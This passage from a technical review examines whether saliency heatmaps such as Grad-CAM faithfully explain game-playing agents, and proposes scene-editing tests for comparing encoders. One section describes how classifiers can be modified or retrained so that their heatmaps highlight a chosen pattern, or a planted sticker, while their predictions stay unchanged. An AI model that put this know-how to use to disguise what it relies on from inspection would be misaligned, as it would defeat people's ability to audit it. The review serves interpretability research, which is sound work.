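One response is to also remove the highlighted pixels from the training images and train a new network. If it performs as well as the old one, the missing pixels weren't necessary. But the heatmap being tested came from the old network. Schwenke and Atzmueller note another problem, which is that the masks themselves can carry information. For example, if every enemy in Counter-Strike were blanked out, an agent could learn to shoot at the enemy-shaped holes.

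The objection matters less when comparing two heatmap methods on one network. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found in 2026 that HiResCAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM in deletion tests, and any strangeness in the altered images affected the same network both times. But two encoders may respond very differently to the same blur if one was trained on millions of varied photographs, probably including blurry ones, and the other on 40 minutes of sharp Minecraft frames.

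Each encoder needs its own random baseline, because blurring an arbitrary region can lower one agent's logit more than another's. Suppose that blurring the highlighted region lowers the first agent's logit by 0.5 and the second's by 2, while blurring random regions of the same size lowers them by 0.1 and 1.6. Without the baselines, the second encoder's map seems far more faithful, but the highlighted region adds only 0.4 to the drop for each agent.

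### Networks whose reasoning is known

Neither of these tests compares the heatmap with a known right answer. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) created one by training networks on artificial images, which let them control what the networks used. Each image was 64 by 64 pixels and could contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, placed randomly on a black background.

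The researchers labelled the images by seven rules. In one simple rule, the label is 1 only if the large box is present. In a more complex one, it is 1 only if both boxes are present. In another, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter if it isn't. The researchers checked that each trained network followed its intended rule by testing it on every combination of objects that the rule covered. A heatmap succeeded if more than half of its heat lay on the relevant objects.

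Grad-CAM scored reasonably well on average when one object mattered, but when several did, its score fell further than those of the best methods. Almost no method succeeded on every combination of objects for any of the complex rules. Irrelevant objects drew heat away from the relevant ones even under the simple rules. Larger networks showed the same pattern, and results were worse when the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums.

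Low resolution may partly explain Grad-CAM's difficulty. With 64-pixel images, the last convolutional grid of a standard VGG16 is 4 by 4, so each cell covers 256 pixels, while the small box covers only 16. A map could therefore highlight only the correct cell and still put most of its heat outside the box.

Even so, the complex rules are closer to what a game requires. A competent agent fires when an enemy is in its sights and the weapon is loaded, so its decision depends on two parts of the screen. A heatmap that highlights the enemy but omits the ammunition counter would look sensible but show only part of the rule.

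Schwenke and Atzmueller tested saliency methods on lists of symbols instead of images, with labels determined by logical operations such as AND and OR. They included irrelevant inputs, which a good method should never score above the relevant ones. All the methods missed necessary information in at least some situations, and many gave the irrelevant inputs scores above zero.

When a network combines features with OR, gradients can be zero even for features that affect the output. For example, let a and b measure how strongly an encoder detects two enemies, and let the output be the smaller of 1 and a + b. If both are 1, a slight change in either leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. Grad-CAM's map is then blank, even though removing both enemies would lower the output to 0.

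Frozen encoders suit this kind of test better than end-to-end ones. A researcher can keep the DINOv2 weights that the game agent uses, train a new policy head on a rule with a known answer, and check whether the maps highlight the right objects. An end-to-end encoder has to learn the artificial task from scratch, so the test would examine a different encoder from the one that plays the game.

### Changing the map without changing the behaviour

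In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) altered a VGG-16 classifier so that Grad-CAM produced whatever map they wanted. They added a channel to the last convolutional layer, filled it with a picture of their choice at very high values, and gave it large weights into the next layer. They subtracted a constant that cancelled the channel's contribution exactly.

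The two-by-two example from earlier shows the effect. Its map before the ReLU was [4, 1; −3, −1]. Add a third channel that always contains [0, 0; 0, 100], and let the output include the term

10 × (sum of the channel) − 1,000

This term is always 0, so the network behaves as before. But its gradient is 10 in every cell, so Grad-CAM gives the channel an importance weight of 10 and adds 1,000 to the bottom right cell. The map becomes [4, 1; −3, 999], and after rescaling, only the bottom right corner is visible. HiResCAM would wrongly highlight the same corner, because the gradient doesn't vary between cells.

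Every image produced a smiley-shaped heatmap when the extra channel contained a smiley face. Accuracy was 71.594%, up from 71.592%, a difference the researchers attribute to rounding. In another version, the heatmaps looked normal unless the image contained a particular sticker, in which case they highlighted it.

An inspector could find the extra channel in the network's design. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, produced misleading maps without changing the design. They continued training three ordinary classifiers with an added loss term that favored such maps. In one experiment, they tried to move the heat to the border of every image. By their criterion, this worked on 97.3% of images for ResNet50, 89.2% for VGG19 and 81.8% for DenseNet121. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points.

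The new maps would be correct if retraining had changed what the networks relied on, as it might have. Heo and colleagues checked this with a DenseNet121 that they had retrained to lower the heatmap values of the pixels that were originally hottest. When they removed pixels in the order given by the original network's map, the altered network's predictions degraded almost exactly as much as the original's. Following the altered network's own map degraded its predictions less than removing pixels at random. The altered network therefore still used much the same regions, but its map highlighted other regions.

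Viering and colleagues partly defend Grad-CAM, writing that it is "not 'broken'", that it has proved useful for normally trained networks, and that nobody designed it to withstand sabotage. This is a fair reply for game-playing agents, since their developers have no obvious reason to disguise the heatmaps. Grad-CAM also explains a particular layer, so two networks that compute the same answer through different features should arguably have different maps, but this doesn't justify relying on a map that identifies important pixels less well than chance.

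Viering and colleagues also argue that ordinary training could accidentally produce a network with misleading Grad-CAM maps. Neither study shows how often this happens. Both studies show that two networks can depend on the image in nearly the same way and have completely different Grad-CAM maps, so different maps alone don't prove that two encoders use different information.

### How far the metrics agree

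*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 saliency methods using 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness, including insertion and deletion. Its image experiments used three datasets and three architectures: ResNet50, EfficientNet and a vision transformer.

The metrics often disagreed. For four of the methods, including the simple method of covering patches, their agreement was significantly better than that of random rankings in only about 27% of cases. In one example, the faithfulness metrics also disagreed strongly about Grad-CAM. Overall, Grad-CAM's faithfulness on images was average, but its robustness, the map's stability under small changes, was high. The map's small number of cells may contribute to this robustness, since a coarse map has little detail to lose.

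Faithfulness metrics differed most on methods based on a transformer's attention weights. One of these methods ranked first of 17 on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. A researcher who reported only one metric could present the method as the best or close to the worst.

Most methods' rankings carried over fairly well from one architecture to another, but those of Grad-CAM and its relatives varied more. Klein and colleagues suggest that the last convolutional layer of one network and the final token layers of another may not capture the same content. They recommend averaging maps from several layers, which makes the result more stable but can blur the location. The rankings only compare methods with each other, so they don't measure how faithful any one method is. But the variation suggests that Grad-CAM may be a better guide to one encoder than to another, which is a problem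 for any study that compares encoders by their maps.

### An impossibility result that does not cover Grad-CAM

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network will behave. The proof has three conditions:

- The method is complete, which means that its scores add up to the difference between the output for this image and the output for some baseline, such as an average over other images.
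- The method is linear, so the map for the sum of two networks' outputs is the sum of their maps.
- The networks are flexible enough to represent functions with many bends, as neural networks easily are.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, meet the first two conditions, but their scores do not always show how a small change in the input would affect the output. Suppose a network has a single input x, and its output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual value x = 1. A complete method must give x a score of 1, whether the output rises steadily between the two points or climbs to 2 and falls back to 1. Lowering x slightly from 1 would reduce the output in the first case and raise it in the second.

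The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's scores don't generally add up to a difference in output and its ReLU breaks linearity. If the target layer feeds only average pooling and one linear layer, the map before the ReLU meets both conditions with respect to the target layer's activations, apart from a constant factor. But the rest of the network is then a linear function of those activations, so the third condition fails.

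This exemption doesn't make Grad-CAM reliable. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient for small enough changes, because the gradient measures their effect directly. But an enemy disappearing is a large change, and Grad-CAM's averaging can also discard some of the gradient's local information. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about the network and answering it by running the network repeatedly on altered inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features together. For an agent in a shooting game, the enemy and the ammunition counter could form one such group.

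### Covering both regions in both agents

Suppose that agent A's heatmap highlights an enemy and agent B's highlights a wall. The encoders may use different information, or both may use the enemy while Grad-CAM gives a wrong map for B. Heo and colleagues' pixel-removal check suggests a way to tell, which is to cover each map's hottest region in both agents. With made-up numbers, the result might be:

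| Region covered | Fall in A's attack logit | Fall in B's attack logit |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest tenth of A's map (enemy) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Hottest tenth of B's map (wall) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Random tenth of the frame | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Here both agents depend on the enemy, and B's map is wrong. If the encoders used different information, covering the enemy would mainly affect A and covering the wall would mainly affect B. The maps should be on a common grid before the test so that the covered regions have similar shapes. The test is also worth repeating with a second kind of covering, such as a patch of background from the same frame.

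This test takes only a few extra runs of each network per frame. Schäfer and colleagues' Counter-Strike agents would be good candidates, because most of the frozen encoders' maps were less clearly tied to enemies. The agents with those maps may depend less on visible enemies, or they may depend on them just as much and have less faithful maps.

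## Testing whether a highlighted object explains the agent's behaviour

Covering part of a frame can show that an agent's output depends on the pixels there, but not what information the agent uses from them. If the attack logit falls when a blur hides an enemy, the agent may have been responding to the enemy, to its shadow, or to a colour that enemies share. To find out whether the agent acts because of the enemy, researchers have to change the enemy and keep the rest of the game the same. Few studies have done this, and in some of them a sensible-looking heatmap supported the wrong explanation.

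### Heatmaps that exposed a planted shortcut

Saliency maps did well in an experiment by Greydanus and colleagues, who planted a shortcut in three Atari games and checked whether their maps would reveal it. Their method blurs one spot of the current frame at a time:

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A

Here I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen spot and fades out within a few pixels. The spot's score is half the sum of the squared changes in the action logits y:

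S = ½ Σ_a (y_a − y′_a)²

If blurring the ball lowers the "up" logit by 1 and raises the "down" logit by 1, the ball scores 1. Squaring these changes removes their signs, so the map cannot show which action the ball makes more likely. The researchers scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies of an 80 by 80 frame.

The researchers created a shortcut by adding "hint pixels" to the top of every frame to mark the action a strong "expert" agent preferred. Some agents learned to predict the expert's action from these frames. Control agents learned from frames with random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. After three million frames of training, all the agents scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. In Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, the two kinds differed clearly in their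 saliency maps.

The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video only | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% of the students said that the second agent mainly used the hint pixels, the same share that had named the ball without them. The maps clearly helped, but the gain in the first row is seven students, and answering the same question twice may have prompted some students to look for a reason to change their answer.

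The experiment shows that saliency maps can expose a shortcut that occupies its own area of the screen. This was an easy case because the hint pixels were separate from everything else and carried only one piece of information. A highlighted ball is harder to interpret, since the agent could be using the ball's position, its speed or just its presence.

### Forty-six claims and three checks

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps of game-playing agents. It drew on a pool of 90 papers and collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. They gave further evidence for only three.

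One of the three concerned the submarine game Seaquest. The maps suggested that the agent did not understand its oxygen supply, and in further games it did mostly die of suffocation. In another, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent did not eat it. Eight of the 46 claims came from Greydanus and colleagues, including their explanation of the winning shot in Pong. The hint-pixel experiment supports their method but did not test any of these eight claims.

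Some of the claims could not be tested at all. For example, one paper stated that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could prove this wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims:

the map highlights {objects} ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, which results in {a behaviour}

For the Minecraft agent, a claim in this form might be that the map highlights the trunk because the agent has learned to detect trunks within reach, and detecting one causes it to attack. Unlike "the agent attends to trees", this claim specifies both an object to change and a behaviour to watch.

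Practice seems to have changed little since then. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studies typically make maps for a single agent on a few frames and interpret them by eye.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

A blur changes the pixels but not the game state, which is the game's record of where everything is. It also produces unfamiliar pictures. Greydanus and colleagues describe their blur as making the agent less certain where the ball is, whereas moving the ball tests how the agent responds when the ball is somewhere else.

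Atrey and colleagues changed the game state and let the game draw the new frame. They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. These changes can still alter more than intended, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, teleporting the player next to an enemy also changes the player's distance from every other enemy, so any change in behaviour has several possible causes.

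They tested three kinds of saliency map. Jacobian maps use the gradient of the logits with respect to each pixel, perturbation maps use the blurring method above, and object maps hide one whole object at a time.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it, and their maps highlight the tunnel. The first test examined whether this highlight means that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways with the tunnel intact, the saliency on the tunnel weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the change, so they also moved the ball and paddle left with the bricks, but the original pattern did not return. The highlight therefore depended on where the tunnel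 was, which counts against the idea that the agent recognises tunnels in general. But the researchers measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball, so it may still have aimed at tunnels in the places where it usually dug them.

The second test used Amidar, in which the player covers a board's paths while avoiding enemies. The maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. Amidar is so predictable that an agent could use the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers froze the score, repeatedly reset it to zero, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, often because it died early, but the saliency on the score followed much the same course as before. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (−0.10 to 0.29).

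Atrey and colleagues correctly conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, but their result partly supports the maps. The maps suggested that the agent used the score, and changing the score did affect its play. An agent that relies on the score will do so whether the number is right or wrong, so saliency should stay steady when the score is changed. The maps could not show how the agent used the score.

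In the third test, the researchers checked whether enemies in Amidar become more salient as they get closer, which would suggest that the agent has learned to avoid nearby enemies. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the perturbation maps showed a weak relationship, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was statistically significant. The object and Jacobian maps showed no clear effect of moving the enemies either. In ordinary play, an enemy's distance changes along with the player's position and the stage of the game, so something other than distance may have produced the original pattern.

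### Whether the same holds for Grad-CAM

These tests covered two games and did not include Grad-CAM, so their figures don't apply to it. The main limitation still applies, because any heatmap gives each location only one value. Suppose one agent attacks whenever it detects an enemy and another attacks only when the enemy raises a weapon. Both heatmaps highlight the enemy just before an attack. A more accurate heatmap would not distinguish the agents, because they use the same part of the screen and differ only in what they respond to there.

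Grad-CAM might also pass the Breakout test when the tunnel it highlights has no effect on the agent's output. Suppose a channel responds to gaps in the wall and feeds directly into a linear output, with a gradient of 2 in every cell on the right half of the screen and 0 on the left half. Grad-CAM averages these to 1 and applies that weight everywhere. If the tunnel moves from right to left, the highlight follows it at the same strength, even though the tunnel's contribution to the output has dropped to zero. Tests of Grad-CAM should therefore measure how the agent's output changes as well as whether the highlight follows the object.

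### The opponent's paddle in Pong

An importance map can highlight sensible objects and still mislead about why an agent acts. The clearest example comes from Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that scored well. The agents' importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a person would expect of a good player. But when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agents could no longer catch the ball, even though it was still visible.

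The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. The agents had apparently learned to use it that way. Hiding the paddle might have disrupted them just because the screen looked unfamiliar, so Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after returning the ball. They also built agents that choose actions based on a list of object properties and relations. Preventing these agents from using the opponent's position corrected the problem, which is good evidence for the explanation.

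Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this approach to more than 30 Atari games by editing the console's memory. They compared agents with human players on 15 altered games, most of them easier than the originals. In the road-crossing game Freeway, for example, the cars stood still. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, while even the most adaptable of the ordinary pixel-based agents lost more than half its performance in ten. Delfosse and colleagues' object-based agents did better, losing less than 30% in nine games.

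This shows that the agents depended on details that people don't need. It doesn't show which details, since a change that makes a game easier for people may still be unlike the network's training data. Changing something equally visible that should not affect play would be a useful control.

### Why copying a player invites the wrong explanation

The Pong agents learned from rewards, but agents that learn by copying people are also prone to such mistakes, through the causal confusion described earlier. A demonstrator's action usually has a cause, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and some accompanying cues, such as the brake light on the dashboard. If the cue is always present when the driver brakes, an agent can predict braking equally well from the cause or the cue, so the training loss doesn't show which one it uses. The difference appears only when the agent drives, because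 an agent that relies on the brake light will never start braking.

The example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which reproduced the problem in Atari games by printing a number for the previous action on each frame. In Pong, agents that saw the number predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings but earned less reward when they played. The paper also cites a driving study in which giving the agent the car's past positions improved its predictions but nearly doubled the average number of collisions, though the results varied widely.

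An agent can predict a player's actions accurately just by repeating the previous action. Suppose a Minecraft player alternates between holding the attack button for two seconds and releasing it for two seconds. At 20 frames per second, the action changes once every 40 frames, so this shortcut predicts the player's action correctly 97.5% of the time. But if the agent plays by itself and starts with the button released, it will never press the button and so never chop a tree.

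The problem also appears with human demonstrations. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) recorded people playing 15 Atari games and trained agents to copy them. The agents scored lower in all 15 games when the previous action was visible on the screen, with a median drop of about 26%. As a remedy, *GABRIL* proposes recording where the players look and training the encoder's last convolutional layer to be most active there. This raised scores by an average of 27% over ordinary copying when the previous action was visible. Heatmaps from these agents look more sensible, but that is weak evidence of why the agents act as they do, because the training directly shaped the layer that the heatmaps come from.

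A heatmap can expose a cue that has its own place in the image, such as a brake light or a printed number. It is much less useful when the cue is in the agent's memory. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, in which an agent that receives earlier frames can work out its previous action from them and repeat it.

A heatmap can also look right when the misleading cue is part of the correct object. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robot policies trained to pack food using demonstrations that always started with two burgers on the table. The policies learned to use "one burger left" as the signal for the next step, instead of keeping track of what they had packed. A heatmap that highlighted the remaining burger would look reasonable despite this shortcut.

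The Minecraft agents could have a similar problem. Most encoders' heatmaps highlighted signs of progress in chopping the tree, but cracks appear in a block only when the player is already hitting it, just as the brake light comes on only when the driver is already braking. An agent might have learned to keep attacking when it detects cracks without learning when to start.

Comparing failures with successes can also point to the wrong cause. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf in one of two directions, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background often accompanied the horizontal pull, and the robot learned to rely on the background. It succeeded only 44% of the time when tested with that background. A method that compared failed and successful states identified the stacked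 book as the cause. Another method traced the failures to the demonstrations that caused them, and rebalancing the training data accordingly raised success to 84%.

More data may reduce causal confusion but will not always remove it. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* trained game-playing models with up to 1.2 billion parameters on more than 8,300 hours of human play. Larger models and more training increased reliance on the real causes of the players' actions. However, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem a standing hazard and describes a case in which part of a network can copy its input to match its training target exactly. No amount of data removes that shortcut, because copying always fits the target. The agents in the 22-encoder study learned Minecraft and Counter-Strike from less than an hour of play each, so the amount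 of data protected them far less.

### A villager mistaken for a tree

*Interpretability in Action* shows how changing the scene can reveal a mistake that a heatmap doesn't show. The paper examines VPT, a Minecraft agent that OpenAI trained on about 70,000 hours of recorded play and then improved with reinforcement learning. Gradient saliency maps highlighted the tree while VPT was chopping it. When VPT was farther away, they highlighted the leaves more than the trunk.

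The researchers knew that vision networks often recognise objects by features that just accompany them, so they first looked for villagers standing under leaves. VPT sometimes attacked these villagers, but they quickly ran away. The researchers then replaced a tree's trunk with a villager in brown clothes and held it in place with invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. This would have been hard to predict from the saliency maps, because when a real tree and a villager under leaves were both in view, slightly more of the saliency fell on the real tree.

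The experiment refutes the idea that VPT attacks only trees, but it doesn't show which feature of the scene caused the mistake. The scene combined brown clothes, leaves, logs overhead and a villager who could not move. Testing the same villager without leaves, or in clothes of another colour, would help separate the effects of these features. The researchers also acknowledge that they studied only one trained copy of VPT, and that a copy trained with another seed might behave differently.

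The study also shows why single episodes are poor evidence. Given a choice between a tree and diamond ore, VPT went for the tree in one episode and the ore in the next. In another test, it dropped the logs it had just received, and the researchers needed more than 500 further episodes to see it happen again. For most of their later experiments, they therefore compared action probabilities on identical sequences of frames. These comparisons can still miss a real influence if they use only moments when VPT is nearly certain what to do, because switching off small parts of the network had almost no effect at such moments.

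### Comparing two encoders by editing the scene

The same approach could test whether two Minecraft agents with different encoders chop trees for the same reasons. Suppose both heatmaps highlight the tree, and the proposed explanation is that each agent has learned to recognise the trunk and so attacks when the trunk is close.

1. **Record clips.** Record about 200 five-second clips in which a player approaches a single tree but has not yet hit it. Save the game state so that the game can redraw each clip.
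2. **Edit the tree.** Redraw each clip with the same player movements and one change throughout: remove the tree, move it to the other side of the view, change its bark, or change its leaves. Editing the whole clip keeps the original tree out of the agent's memory.
3. **Make a control.** Redraw each clip with a similar change to something that should not matter, such as removing a mound of earth or recolouring a patch of ground.
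4. **Measure both agents.** Show every version to both agents, starting with empty memories. Record the attack logit and the camera outputs on the last frame, and the share of heat on the tree in the unedited clip.

Effect sizes need a common scale, because one agent's logits may vary more than the other's. If z_edit and z_control are the attack logits after the edit and after the control change, and σ is the standard deviation of that agent's attack logit over ordinary frames, the effect of the edit is

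E = (z_control − z_edit)/σ

A positive value means that changing the tree lowered the attack logit more than the control change did. With made-up numbers, the results might be:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tree's share of heat divided by its share of area | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| E, tree removed | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| E, bark changed | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| E, leaves changed | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Both heatmaps highlight the tree, and removing it confirms that both agents depend on it. But the claim about the trunk holds only for agent A. Agent B relies on the leaves, so it would probably do badly in a snowy forest. A coarse heatmap could hardly show this difference between the agents, because a single cell may cover both bark and leaves.

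Other results would count against the heatmaps themselves:

| Heat on the tree | Effect of removing it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The agent depends on the tree, and the other edits can show what it responds to |
| High | Near zero | The claim fails for the attack action |
| Low | Large | The heatmap missed something the agent uses |
| Low | Near zero | The tree has little influence on attacking in this scene |

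The second row holds only if nothing else compensated for the missing tree, so each clip should contain only one tree. The heat should be measured on maps for both directions of each output.

Moving the tree tests a separate claim, that the agent uses the tree's position to steer. If it does, the horizontal camera output should change direction when the tree moves from left to right. If the output doesn't change, the agent may detect that a tree is present without using its position, however bright the highlight is. The clips should include trees at several distances, because an agent might rely on the leaves when steering from far away and on the bark when attacking up close. *What Matters, When?* (2026) makes a similar point about robots by examining both which cue misleads a policy and when the mistake affects its behaviour.

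Comparing the encoders requires using the heat on the tree to predict the effect of removing it. If agent A's map has more heat on the tree than agent B's, removing the tree should affect A more. If it affects both equally, the difference between the maps does not show that one agent relies on the tree more than the other. Within each agent, clips with more heat on the tree should also show larger effects. A correlation near zero across the 200 clips would mean that the amount of heat is a poor guide to the tree's importance, even if the map highlights the tree every time. As in any comparison of heatmaps, each encoder needs several seeds.

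Edited scenes can still be unfamiliar to an agent that learned from 40 minutes of play. Pink bark, for example, might confuse it for reasons unrelated to trees. Replacing an oak with a pale-barked birch is better because the game contains both. If the control change affects the agent nearly as much as the edit does, the agent is probably reacting to the unfamiliar picture.

The cracks in the wood need a different test, one that separates them from the trunk they normally appear with. One scene would show a trunk within reach but no cracks, and an agent that responds to trunks should attack there. Another would show cracks on a block that the player has no reason to break, and an agent that relies on cracks should attack that block. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests robots similarly, pairing each instruction with a visual cue that accompanied a different task in training and counting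 how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue.

In Counter-Strike, the equivalent edits are to remove an enemy, move it, or recolour the wall behind it. Recolouring the wall would also test Schäfer and colleagues' suggestion that frozen encoders do poorly because enemies blend into the grey background. If they are right, removing an enemy should change the behaviour of agents with frozen encoders more when the wall contrasts with the enemy than when it is grey. Finding no such difference would count against the suggestion, but less strongly than finding one would support it, because the policy heads were trained on grey scenes and may be unable to use a clearer signal.

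Finally, the agents should play on from some of the edited scenes, because a change in a logit does not always change what an agent achieves. Reliably distinguishing a 25% success rate from a 20% one takes about 1,100 attempts at each version of the scene, so it makes sense to run full games only for edits that noticeably change the logits.
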